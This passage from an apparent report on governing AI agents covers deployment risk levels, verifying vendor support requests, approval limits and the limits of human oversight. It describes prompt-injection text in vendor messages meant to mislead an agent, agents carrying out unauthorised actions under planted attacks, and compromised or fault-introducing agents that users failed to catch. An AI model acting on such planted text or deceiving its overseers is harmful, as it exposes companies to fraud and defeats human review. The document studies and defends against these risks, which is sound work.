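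Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton, nevertheless presents the additional senior reviews as fact.

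NDTV later reported a different rule, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents. It described a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews and written documentation for each change to 335 of Amazon's most important systems. That rule depends on the system's importance and applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* attributes nearly 120,000 lost orders to an incident on 2 March in which Amazon's AI coding assistant was reportedly a key contributor. Amazon reportedly lost about 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval. If these reports are right, a special rule for AI-written code would not have covered the larger outage. An executor that blocks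 unapproved deployments would at least have held that change until somebody reviewed it.

Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but gave no data. Studies published since March provide some data, but most count reverts, in which engineers undo a change, or other proxies for incidents.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of changes at Google. Engineers reverted AI-generated C++ code about 0.9 times as often as human-written code. But before release, the AI-generated code failed to build about 1.3 times as often and drew 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve. The AI-generated changes were also larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human-written changes. Google's tests and reviewers may therefore have caught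 problems that would reach production in a company with weaker checks.

Results from open-source projects vary by agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted commits by OpenHands, another agent, 34% more often. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that could break other software in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Agents and people may take on different work, so neither comparison shows who would do better on the same task.

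*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that authors at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier generally. The study calls the bug-fix result suggestive because it couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

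By contrast, DORA's 2025 survey linked AI to less stable delivery, as Google Cloud (2025) also reports. A personal blog, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), attributes more alarming figures to a 2026 DORA report: 242% more incidents per code submission and nearly 60% more incidents a month. These figures are a poor basis for setting a risk level, because both could describe the same teams only if the number of submissions had fallen by about half, and the blog reports that teams were completing more work.

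Agents can cause more incidents even if each of their changes is as safe as a person's, because they increase the number of changes. According to Adams and colleagues, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. If 0.2% of changes are harmful, 10,000 changes include 20 harmful ones, and 15,100 include about 30. Changes may also get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes in open-source AI projects less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

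Meta's rules depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the change, and some are looser for AI. Its automated system can merge low-risk changes without human review. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% to qualify. The limit is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for approved recurring tasks, such as removing unused code. Each recurring task needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections, and Meta limits how many of the task's changes can be merged in a day. A language model must also find no sign of risk in the code. A person always reviews code subject to financial-reporting controls.

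The 535,290 changes this system reviewed had one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes and one-third the revert rate. Selection could explain most of that difference, since Meta sends the system the changes it expects to be safe. The figures do show that a company with Meta's tests and monitoring can let software handle many low-risk changes without a high incident rate.

On this evidence, AI authorship alone shouldn't raise a deployment's risk level. The level should rise if the agent is unproven, the change is unusually large, or no person has reviewed it. The company should record which agent and model version wrote each change, and start a new track record when the model changes. This also prevents a new agent from being credited with the good record of the engineer whose account it uses.

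### From a level to an action

A company without a trained model can start by treating an incident as more likely if the change is unusually large, touches a file that caused an incident in the past year, or comes from an agent without a clean record. It can then consider how bad a failure would be and whether a rollback would fix it.

| | Little harm | Serious but reversible harm | Serious and irreversible harm |
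|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chance | Low | Medium | High |
| Raised chance | Medium | High | High |

The checkout fix, which adds a column and lengthens a timeout, is medium risk. It has an ordinary chance of failing, and a failure would stop payments, but rolling back to the old version takes minutes. A deployment that deletes a column of customer data is high risk even if it is only one line long and has a very low score.

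The company should check its risk levels by comparing incidents per deployment at each level. Incident totals alone would be misleading, because low-risk deployments can cause most incidents simply by being numerous. If medium-risk deployments fail no more often than low-risk ones and do no more harm, the rules aren't separating the two levels by risk and need changing.

The actions below are an illustration, and each company has to set its own.

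| Risk level | Required action (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Low | Software checks the artifact, its origin and its tests. A signed standing permission covers the deployment, which starts with 5% of customers and rolls back automatically. |
| Medium | The same checks, and one engineer who didn't instruct the agent approves the exact record on an approval device. |
| High | The same checks, and two engineers approve, at least one of whom knows the service. They first test the rollback or, if data could be lost, restore a backup as a trial. The release starts with 1% of customers where possible, at a time when both engineers are available. |

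## Checking that a vendor support message is real

A deployment usually starts inside the company, but a support request arrives from outside. An email, call or chat message in a vendor's name asks an employee for access, a password reset, a file or a software installation. The company has to find out where the request came from before it can judge the risk, and it needs separate answers to three questions:

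- Did the vendor send the message?
- Does it belong to an open support case?
- Is the request safe to grant?

A fraudster can quote a real case number from a stolen email. A real technician on a real case may ask for far more access than the repair needs. A vendor may also send a genuine security warning that isn't tied to any case.

### What email authentication establishes

Mail servers use three standards to check where an email came from. All three concern the sender's domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

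- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its email. The receiving server checks that the message came from one of them. It looks up the domain in a return address that readers normally don't see.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to the message. The receiving server checks it with a public key that the domain's owner has published.
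- DMARC links these checks to the sender's address that the reader does see. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the same domain as that address.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of DMARC, which dates from May. A domain's owner can state how receivers should treat messages that fail the DMARC check, but each receiver makes its own decision. The owner can also ask for reports on the use of the domain.

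A pass shows that a system authorised by the domain's owner sent the email, but the domain may not belong to the vendor, since anyone can register a similar-looking domain and set up all three standards for it. A failure is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove fraud, because forwarding can make a genuine email fail.

Some mail programs also mark verified senders. According to Google's *Learn about verified emails*, a blue checkmark in Gmail means the sender has verified ownership of both the email address and the brand logo. Gmail relies on DMARC and a certificate for the logo. A fraudster would struggle to get a certificate for the vendor's logo, so the checkmark makes a lookalike domain easier to spot, but it does not verify the request in the email.

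### Fraudulent requests from genuine addresses

In June 2025, fraudsters used the contact form of Trezor, the hardware wallet maker, to make its support system send emails that looked like replies from its staff. Nobody had broken into Trezor's internal systems, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Phishers Exploit Trezor’s Own Support System in Latest Crypto Scam* (2025).

Zendesk, which runs help desks for other companies, had a similar problem on a larger scale. In October 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of support notifications within a few hours. They came from the real addresses of companies such as The Washington Post, Discord and NordVPN, but strangers had written the subject lines, because these companies let unverified people open support tickets. Zendesk recommends accepting tickets only from verified users but leaves the choice to its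 customers, and its limits on volume did not stop the messages. Paubox's *Abused Zendesk support portals fuel global spam surge* reports that another wave began on 18 January 2026. Most of these messages were a nuisance, but a fraudulent request could have arrived the same way.

Fraudsters have since misused many other services. In *Parasitizing trust*, Brown (2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers saw more than 25 legitimate platforms abused in a year, including file-sharing, payment and AI services. In two campaigns with about 1,400 messages, genuine order emails from Staples and Dell contained a "helpline" number belonging to the fraudsters. One of the Dell emails confirmed a $736.09 software purchase, and a recipient who hadn't bought anything might well call to cancel it. The emails Brown analysed passed DKIM and DMARC checks. TechRadar's *Scammers hijack real Shopify notifications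 to swindle victims* describes a refund scam from August 2026 that also used real notifications.

In all these cases, a company's system put a stranger's text into a message and sent it under the company's name. Zorz (2026) argues in *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* that platform owners should check what users enter before their systems send it. That would help, but a customer can't tell from an email whether the vendor has done so.

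A fraudster may also control a real employee's email account. KnowBe4's *When a “Contact Us” Form Becomes “Contact a Cybercriminal”* notes that messages from such accounts pass DMARC, and that fraudsters get better results by writing to people who already know the sender. The vendor's customers would be obvious targets.

### Calls and chats

A caller can fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. Phone companies in some countries, including the United States, can sign a call to confirm that the caller has the right to use the number. The signature doesn't confirm who is speaking or why they are calling.

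Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* explains that when a call seems to come from a participating bank, an Android phone can now check the call with the bank's app and hang up if the bank can't confirm it. A bank can also register numbers that it never uses for outgoing calls, so that the phone ends any call that appears to come from them. The first participants were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, according to Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave*. The feature covers financial institutions, so it doesn't help with a call from a software vendor.

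A support message can be fake even when it arrives through a familiar chat program. In *IT helpdesk impersonation hits Microsoft Teams once again*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that Microsoft had warned of an ongoing campaign in which fraudsters posed as a company's IT help desk.

### Looking up the case

The company can avoid relying on the message by asking the vendor through a connection it set up earlier. When it signs the contract, an administrator records the address of the vendor's support portal and a phone number, and creates a read-only login for the portal. A lookup service, a small program the agent can't change, holds that login. The procedure then has six steps:

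1. The agent reads the message and extracts the claimed vendor, the case number, the request and any deadline. It opens no links or attachments and calls no numbers.
2. The agent gives the vendor's name and the case number to the lookup service. The service takes the portal's address from its own list, never from the message.
3. The service finds out whether the case is open, who opened it and what the vendor's staff have asked for in it.
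4. Trusted code puts the vendor, case, request and result on an approval card. The agent drafts the action that would meet the request, such as creating a temporary account, and the executor writes the action record.
5. The person responsible for the affected system reads the card on her approval device, and approves or refuses the action.
6. If she approves, the executor carries out the action. An employee answers the vendor in the portal and doesn't reply to the original message.

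The result has to come from the lookup service because the message may contain text meant to mislead the agent, such as a claim that the case is already verified. A misled agent could look up the wrong case, but the card would show that case's number, and the agent couldn't change "not found" to "confirmed".

An open support case alone is weak evidence that a message is real, because some vendors let strangers open one. The service has to distinguish what the vendor's signed-in staff wrote from what anyone else submitted. If the portal doesn't show the difference, an employee should call the vendor to ask. Some portals don't let software connect, so an employee has to look up the case using a saved bookmark.

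| Result | What it means | What the approver does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The vendor's staff made this request in an open case | Decides whether the request is safe |
| Different | The case exists, but the vendor's staff did not make this request in it | Refuses and asks the vendor in the portal |
| Not found | The vendor has no such case for this company | Refuses and reports the message |
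| Not checked | The portal didn't answer | Waits, or has someone call the number on file |

Even a confirmed request may be unsafe, and often there is a safer way to meet it.

| Request | Safer way to meet it |
|---|---|
| A login for a technician | A named account with few rights that expires within hours |
| A log file | A copy without passwords or customer data, uploaded to the case in the portal |
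| A software installation | The vendor's usual download, with its signature checked, deployed like any other release |
| A password reset | The employee resets it herself on the usual login page and tells nobody the new password |

The company can refuse some requests no matter who makes them. Apple lists requests its representatives never make when they contact a customer, such as asking for a password or two-factor code, or asking the customer to turn off security features or tap "Allow" so that another device can sign in. The company could apply the same list to all its vendors and have the executor block these requests even when the lookup confirms them.

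### Methods already in use

Monzo, a British bank, shows in its app whether a member of its staff is on the phone with the customer, and gives the employee's first name. If the phone is offline, the app shows that the call can't be checked, and Monzo advises customers not to talk to the caller until they are back online. It also warns them about callers who blame a missing confirmation on a technical fault or say they are from a special team. Companies should likewise never treat a vendor support message as verified when the confirmation is missing.

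Monzo's *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023) reports that customers used this feature to report fraud about 700 times a month. Elsewhere, Monzo describes these reports as 700 fraud attempts that customers avoid each month because of the feature. The reports don't establish that the feature made the difference each time, since some customers might have hung up without it. They also exclude customers who were deceived because they never opened the app.

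Revolut has a similar feature that also recognises calls made through other apps. Relay, a banking service for small businesses, sends a notification when one of its support agents calls and keeps a list of verified calls in its app. A company that later suspects fraud could compare that list with its own records.

*What is CallerCheck?*, from the Australian bank CommBank, describes a check that the customer has to start. She asks a caller who claims to be from the bank to send a message to her CommBank app, then logs in and confirms the call. The bank also uses CallerCheck to identify customers who call it, so she should check which kind of call she is confirming. CommBank's business banking staff use the feature, but it doesn't work in CommBiz Mobile, one of the bank's apps for businesses.

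Other companies move part of the conversation into the customer's account. Westpac's *SafeCall* routes some of the bank's calls through its app. Shakepay, a Canadian cryptocurrency platform, sends a chat message inside the account before any sales call, with the caller's name and number. Software vendors could easily do the same by posting a note in the open case before a technician calls.

Anti-phishing codes work for email. *What Is an Anti-Phishing Code* (2023), from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, describes a code of six to eight characters that the customer chooses and Binance includes in every genuine email and text message. A fraudster with a lookalike domain wouldn't know the code. But it is visible to anyone who has seen one of the emails, and to an agent that reads the mailbox. If a vendor's own system sent text written by a stranger, as Dell's did, that email could include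 the right code too. Genuine emails may also lack a code. Bitpanda's *Anti-phishing codes* warns that emails from support staff who deal directly with its VIP customers may not include one, although the customer can ask for it.

A support PIN identifies the customer to the vendor, not the vendor to the customer. A Google Workspace administrator gets a PIN after signing in and reads it to the support team within 60 minutes, before it expires. Workiz's *Generating one-time PIN codes for support* describes a PIN that lasts 20 minutes and also shows what changes the user may request. An employee who reads her PIN to a fraudster learns nothing about the caller and may help the fraudster pose as her company. She should give it only on a call she made to a number on file. Apple's PIN gives no access to a device, account or data, but a company should check whether that is true of its other vendors'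 PINs.

A few products are designed specifically for help-desk calls. With Trusona, the employee asks the caller for a code unique to that support agent and call, then checks it on a separate page. MSP Process' *Technician Verification* page lets employees check someone who claims to work for their outside IT provider. These products come closest to what a company needs for checking a vendor's calls, provided the employee opens the page from her own bookmark rather than a link the caller sends.

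| Method | Example | What the customer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-app call status | Monzo | Whether she is talking to the company's staff | She has to open the app |
| Message during a call | CommBank | Whether the caller can reach her through the app | She has to ask for it |
| Message before a call | Shakepay | Who will call and from which number | She has to read it first |
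| Anti-phishing code | Binance | Whether the sender knows her code | Every genuine message reveals it |
| Code given by the caller | Trusona | Whether it belongs to a real help-desk agent | She has to find the right page |
| Support PIN | Google | Nothing about the caller | A fraudster can misuse it |

None of these methods confirms the exact request. A caller who passes the check could still ask for the wrong thing.

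### A request signed by the vendor

A stronger design has the vendor sign the request itself. The vendor's support system writes a structured request with the customer's name, the case number, the technician, exactly what the technician needs, an expiry time and a nonce. The system signs the request only after a logged-in vendor employee has confirmed it. The customer's approval device checks the signature and displays the fields. If the approver agrees, she signs the customer's action record, which contains the digest of the request. An auditor can later see what the vendor asked for and what the customer granted.

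DKIM already signs email on behalf of the vendor's domain, and it didn't protect the people who received the Dell emails. The mail system signs whatever it sends, including text written by strangers. Signed requests would have the same flaw if the vendor's system signed every notification automatically. The vendor therefore has to sign requests with a key it doesn't use for ordinary mail, and sign only those its own staff have confirmed.

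The device also needs the vendor's real public key. The company can get it when signing the contract and check its *fingerprint*, a digest of the key, over the phone. A second administrator then approves the entry, as with a new supplier's bank account. After that, the device should reject any other key in the vendor's name. Proton Mail uses a similar method for email. Once a user trusts a contact's key, Proton Mail saves it in a digitally signed contact list so that nobody, including Proton, can replace it unnoticed.

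A vendor with fifty technicians shouldn't have them all share one long-lived key. It can keep a main key offline and use it to certify working keys that expire after a day. Its customers then need to store only the main key.

If a thief gets hold of a working key, the vendor adds the key to a signed and dated list of cancelled keys, which the device consults before accepting a request. Suppose the vendor takes time $D$ to discover the theft, the device accepts lists up to age $L$, and the stolen key expires after time $E$. The thief can then use the key for at most

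$$\min(D + L,\ E)$$

If customers rely only on a list of revoked keys that may be an hour old, and the vendor takes three days to notice a theft, the thief can use a stolen key for up to 73 hours. Having keys expire after one day cuts this to 24 hours, provided the thief can't get a new key certified. Updating the list frequently helps only if the vendor notices thefts quickly. If somebody steals the main key, customers can't trust a replacement signed with it, so each of them has to repeat the original check by phone.

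As of December 2026, no vendor appears to offer this complete design, and Foundation has only sketched the idea. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken offers one part of it. *How do I set up PGP/GPG encryption for my email?* explains that Kraken signs emails from two of its addresses using PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages. Kraken publishes its key's 40-character fingerprint on its website. Once a customer has checked that her copy of the key has the same fingerprint, she can set her email software to trust it.

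Kraken signs emails, not structured requests. The customer checks the signature in her email software, which may run on the same computer as her agent. Kraken describes the signature as a feature of automated emails, but a request for access would more often come from a person. Kraken can also encrypt its notifications, but this doesn't identify the sender, because anyone with the customer's public key can encrypt a message to her.

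A company can already check whether the vendor's staff made a request by looking it up in the portal, without waiting for signed requests. The lookup is reliable as long as nobody has tampered with the portal or the lookup service. A signature mainly adds evidence that the company can check without trusting either.

### A request to refuse

Take the email that asks for an administrator account for a technician from the accounting-software vendor before five o'clock. It arrives at 15:10 on a Thursday from the vendor's real address, passes DMARC, and gives a case number and a phone number for questions. The agent extracts the details, the service looks up the case, and the finance systems manager sees this card on her approval device:

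| Field | Approval card |
|---|---|
| Vendor | The accounting-software vendor, on the company's list |
| Case | 60417, opened today at 14:52 through a public form by an unverified person |
| Request in the message | Administrator account for a technician, by 17:00 |
| Request by the vendor's staff | None |
| Result | Different: the vendor's staff did not make this request |

She refuses, and the executor creates no account. An agent that checked only the sender's domain and whether the case existed would have reported the email as genuine, because both checks pass.

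An employee then reports the email to the vendor through the portal, and the security team checks colleagues' mailboxes for similar messages. Nobody calls the number in the email. If a technician does need access, the vendor can request it in a case that the company opened, which should take only a few minutes.

### A request to grant in part

At the same company, invoice exports from the accounting software have failed since an update on Monday, and the financial controller has opened support case 58213. On Friday, a vendor technician uses that case to request an administrator account for a week. The lookup confirms that the request is genuine, but the technician only needs to see why the exports fail, so the agent drafts a more limited grant of access.

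| | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A shared support login | One account in the technician's name |
| Rights | Administrator | Read the export log and export settings |
| Data | Everything in the system | No payroll or supplier bank details |
| Time | Seven days | Friday, 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Connection | From anywhere | Through a company gateway that records the session |

The card shows both columns. The manager approves the second column, and her signature covers the account, rights, data, times and connection. The executor creates the account at 14:00. The technician gets the login details through the portal and must use a second factor to sign in.

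At 16:00 the executor deletes the account, so a stolen login would have worked for two hours instead of 168. The executor also closes any open session, because in some systems a session can continue after its account is deleted, and checks that no new accounts or access keys remain from the technician's session.

Suppose the technician finds that the update changed the export folder. Correcting that setting goes beyond the approved access, so the technician describes the correction in the case and a company employee makes it. If the technician needs another hour, the agent prepares a new record and the manager decides again. The executor should never extend access just because a session is still active.

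### Outages, insiders and emergencies

When the portal is down, the card shows "not checked", and an employee calls the vendor on the number in the contract. Phone lines can fail too. IsDown's *We're experiencing issues with our phone lines* (2026) records an outage of about six hours at Monzo on 2 March, during which the bank asked customers to use the chat in its app. A company should store at least two ways of reaching each important vendor, preferably that don't depend on the same system. If neither works, the employee should hold the request rather than call the number in the message.

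A dishonest employee of the vendor, or a thief using an employee's account, can enter a request in a real case. The lookup would then confirm the request, and any vendor signature on it would be valid. The company's limits on what it grants would still apply, so the technician in the export case would have seen only a log and some settings, whatever the reason for asking. The approver can also check whether the request fits the problem. Repairing an invoice export, for example, does not require payroll data. CommBank's *What are scams that target businesses?* advises staff to question payment instructions and requests for sensitive information no matter who sends them.

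When a request is for broader access, the company can call the vendor and ask a second person there, such as the technician's manager, to confirm it. Vendors that sign their requests could require two employees to confirm the riskiest ones. The company can also have one of its own employees watch the session and end it if the technician opens something unrelated.

An urgent message may be real, such as a warning that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the vendor's software and that customers must install a fix today. Such a warning may not belong to any support case, so the lookup service should also search the security notices on the vendor's site, using the address it has on file. Meanwhile, the company can protect the affected system by disconnecting it from the internet, then reconnect it if the warning turns out to be false. Once an employee has confirmed the notice, the agent prepares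 the fix from the vendor's usual download address, and the on-call engineers approve it like any other high-risk deployment.

Taking a system offline costs money, but the cost is easy to compare with the risk. Suppose the company loses €12,000 for each hour the system is down, and the check takes 15 minutes. The check then costs €3,000. If a fraudster with administrator access would cause €2 million of damage and the check reliably exposes the fraud, it pays for itself when the chance that the message is fraudulent exceeds

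$$\frac{3{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.15\%$$

That is about one urgent message in 670. The company should decide in advance who can take the system offline and which two engineers will have their approval devices with them at night, since a long search for any of these people would cause more delay than the check.

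## Deciding what needs approval and keeping the checks careful

The same few people review payments, deployments and support requests, and every extra approval card leaves them less attention for the rest. A company therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval, then keep checking that its approvers still read the cards.

### Sorting the actions

The executor can sort payments by the amount, whether the company could get the money back, what is new about the payment, and how much the company has already paid out. If these lead to different approval requirements, the executor applies the strictest one. The limits below are for a fictional company.

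| | Automatic | One approver | Two approvers | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to €500 | Up to €50,000 | Above €50,000 | Above the limit set by the board |
| Reversibility | A regular supplier would credit it against the next invoice | The bank or the payee might return it | Final once sent, such as a cryptocurrency transfer | Final, and would erase the company's own records |
| Novelty | Same payee and account as before | New payee, after someone else has approved the supplier record | New kind of payment | Account that nobody has confirmed with the supplier |
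| Total to this payee in 30 days | Up to €2,000 | Up to €200,000 | Above €200,000 | Above the contract's value |

A €300 payment to a regular supplier goes out under a standing permission. If it would bring the supplier's total for the month to €2,050, one person has to approve it. A €300 cryptocurrency transfer needs approval from two people because nobody can reverse it.

For deployments, the risk level already combines most of these factors. For support requests, the company can replace the amount with the rights requested, and replace the running total with all the rights the vendor would then hold.

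A rough calculation helps to set the amount limit. Suppose a review costs $c$, a payment is wrong with probability $p$, and the approver notices a wrong payment with probability $d$. If the company would lose the whole amount of a wrong payment, the review pays for itself when the amount exceeds

$$\frac{c}{p \times d}$$

Ninety seconds of a manager's time at €60 an hour costs €1.50. If one payment in 2,000 to known suppliers is wrong and she catches 80% of those, the limit is €3,750. If one in 100 payments to new payees is wrong, the limit is about €190, so nearly all of them are worth reviewing. But if she catches only 14% of wrong payments, the limit for known suppliers rises to more than €21,000. Careless review is worth so little that a company should measure $d$ before it adds more approvals. Few companies know $p$ accurately either, so there is reason to start with lower limits and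 raise them later.

### Limits that add up

An agent could pay out €48,250 in 97 payments of less than €500 each, and a €500 limit on single payments would stop none of them. This can happen even if the agent isn't compromised, for example when a supplier invoices every delivery separately.

The executor should therefore allow a payment of amount $a$ without approval only if

$$a + \sum_{i} a_i \le L$$

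where the sum covers every automatic payment already sent or waiting during the period, and $L$ is the total limit. Several details decide whether this works:

- The executor counts by receiving account, because two supplier records may lead to the same one.
- All agents share the count. Ten agents with €2,000 each could otherwise send €20,000.
- The period moves with the clock. A daily limit that resets at midnight can allow twice its amount within minutes.
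- A second limit covers all payees together.

The company can also use the overall limit to work out how much it could lose. If automatic payments may total €5,000 in any 24 hours and somebody reviews them every three days, a fault can cost about €15,000 before anyone sees it. Stripe can require approval when the number of requests in a period passes a threshold, but this doesn't limit the total amount paid.

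Harm can also build up across steps that have no monetary amount. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, and both the tool and the recipient are permitted. But the file contains raw invoice rows that the agent copied earlier, so a check of the last step alone could not find the problem.

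The proposed remedy is software that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's original instruction. In tests with planted attacks, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs without the software and in 6 of 120 with it. The agent completed 104 harmless tasks without the software and 100 with it. When the software could observe only some of the agent's steps, it found far fewer violations, so a company needs complete records of what its agents read and write.

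### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can raise a limit can approve everything below it. A change that loosens a rule should therefore need two approvers, at least one from outside the team that benefits, and take effect the next day so that others have time to object. One person should be able to tighten a rule immediately. The agent may suggest a change but has no credential to make one.

The approval card for a new limit should show what the change would have done, because an approver can't work that out from the old and new limits alone. For example, the executor can apply the proposed limit to last quarter's payments and report that 212 of them, worth €71,000, would have gone out without approval.

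Ledger proposes that people set approval policies on secure hardware. Depending on the amount, the counterparty or the time of day, a rule might require three out of five signatures, including the chief financial officer's. The hardware protects the rules from an agent, but the people who sign them can still choose bad ones.

Approvers shouldn't write their own exemptions while they are busy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had created rules that let shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

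### Ten hours or thirty-six minutes

Suppose agents send 400 requests a day to one approver, and each takes 90 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take 10 hours. If she has one hour for approvals, she can spend nine seconds on each. If the rules require her approval for only 24 requests, she can read them all properly in 36 minutes.

People who get too many approval prompts tend to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent's actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

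Extra requests can even make the company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, the reviewer and the software together let through 57% of dangerous actions if every action went to the reviewer, and 42% if only 64% of actions did.

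Both figures are high because the software was bad at recognising danger in the 125 difficult examples. No person took part, and Turan chose how fast the reviewer tired, so a company can't use this model to find its own best number. It can instead measure how well its approvers do on the fifth and the fiftieth request of a day.

### Do people notice changed details?

Banks faced this question before there were agents. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008), AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied banks that confirm each transfer through a second channel. In the version they tested on users, the bank texts the payment details and a code to the customer's phone. The customer is supposed to compare the details with the intended payment before typing in the code.

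*Display Security for Online Transactions*, by Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, reports how often users missed a changed account number in a text message about their transfer. When half of the digits had changed, 21% of users didn't notice. When only one digit in eight had changed, the altered payment went through 61% of the time. In every case, the text message had shown the account that would actually receive the money.

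An approver of agent-prepared payments may be worse at checking account numbers, because international ones are longer than eight digits and she hasn't typed them herself. A modern approval card might help her. Alzomai and colleagues concluded that a machine should make the comparison, and proposed an app that photographs the computer's screen and checks it against the text message. The "New account" warning on an approval card automates the comparison without a photograph.

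The largest gap in the evidence for treasury approvals is that nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with finance staff, a full approval card and a separate device.

### How people review agents' requests

In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

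Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers were not risking their own code, so a finance manager responsible for real money might be more careful. But the test resembles real approvals in one important way, because each tester saw one bad request among many good ones.

Hossain and colleagues tested what the approval screen should contain. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

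| Approval screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

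More information helped, but it took time to read. The last screen's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, participants approved a quarter of the bad requests, although half of the requests they saw were bad. Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

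Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that had been compromised. Three-quarters felt confident that they could spot AI risks, but only 8.6% noticed the deception. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure but often missed those that passed the available checks. In those cases, they stayed confident and kept doing general checks that could not have revealed the fault.

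Supervision does help in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided them by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, which also ended some tasks early. Stopping is a reasonable habit for payments because a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

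Field data suggest that people review agents' work differently as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest to their latest reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no measure of code quality that could show whether reviewers approved more because the code was better or out of habit.

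### When a second approver helps

Suppose each of two approvers misses 20% of altered payees. If their errors are independent, both miss the same one $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the second approver adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In between, with $\rho$ as the correlation between their errors, it is

$$0.04 + 0.16\rho$$

so a correlation of one half gives 12%. Out of 50 altered payees, the company would pay two, six or ten.

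Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, measured how adding a second person affects inspection. Participants searched noisy images for a letter that appeared in a tenth of them. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's results found 70.9%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people, but these pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms as people working alone.

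In a second experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague and spent significantly less time on each image. The pairs still found more than people working alone. The participants were mostly students looking for letters, so the percentages won't carry over to payments, but the drop in effort is a good reason to hide the first approver's answer until the second has answered.

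Two approvers who read the same false card will still make the same mistake, as the approvers at Bybit did, so each should start from different evidence. For instance, one can compare the card with the invoice, and the other can compare it with the contract and the record of the phone call.

In Anthropic's figures, an inattentive person adds little to a good automated check. The AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those 116. Using both checks would have cut the share missed from 11.0% to 10.4%.

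### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Mistakes below the limits go out unread |
| Limits on repeated requests | A genuine correction may have to wait |
| Rotation | More people to train and equip, who know each supplier less well |
| Planted test items | Staff time to write them, 90 seconds for each one, and some goodwill |
| Second approver | Another 36 minutes a day for 24 requests, and a longer wait |
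| AI model as first reviewer | A small fee, some blocked valid requests, and mistakes that recur |
| Standing permissions | One careless approval covers many later actions |

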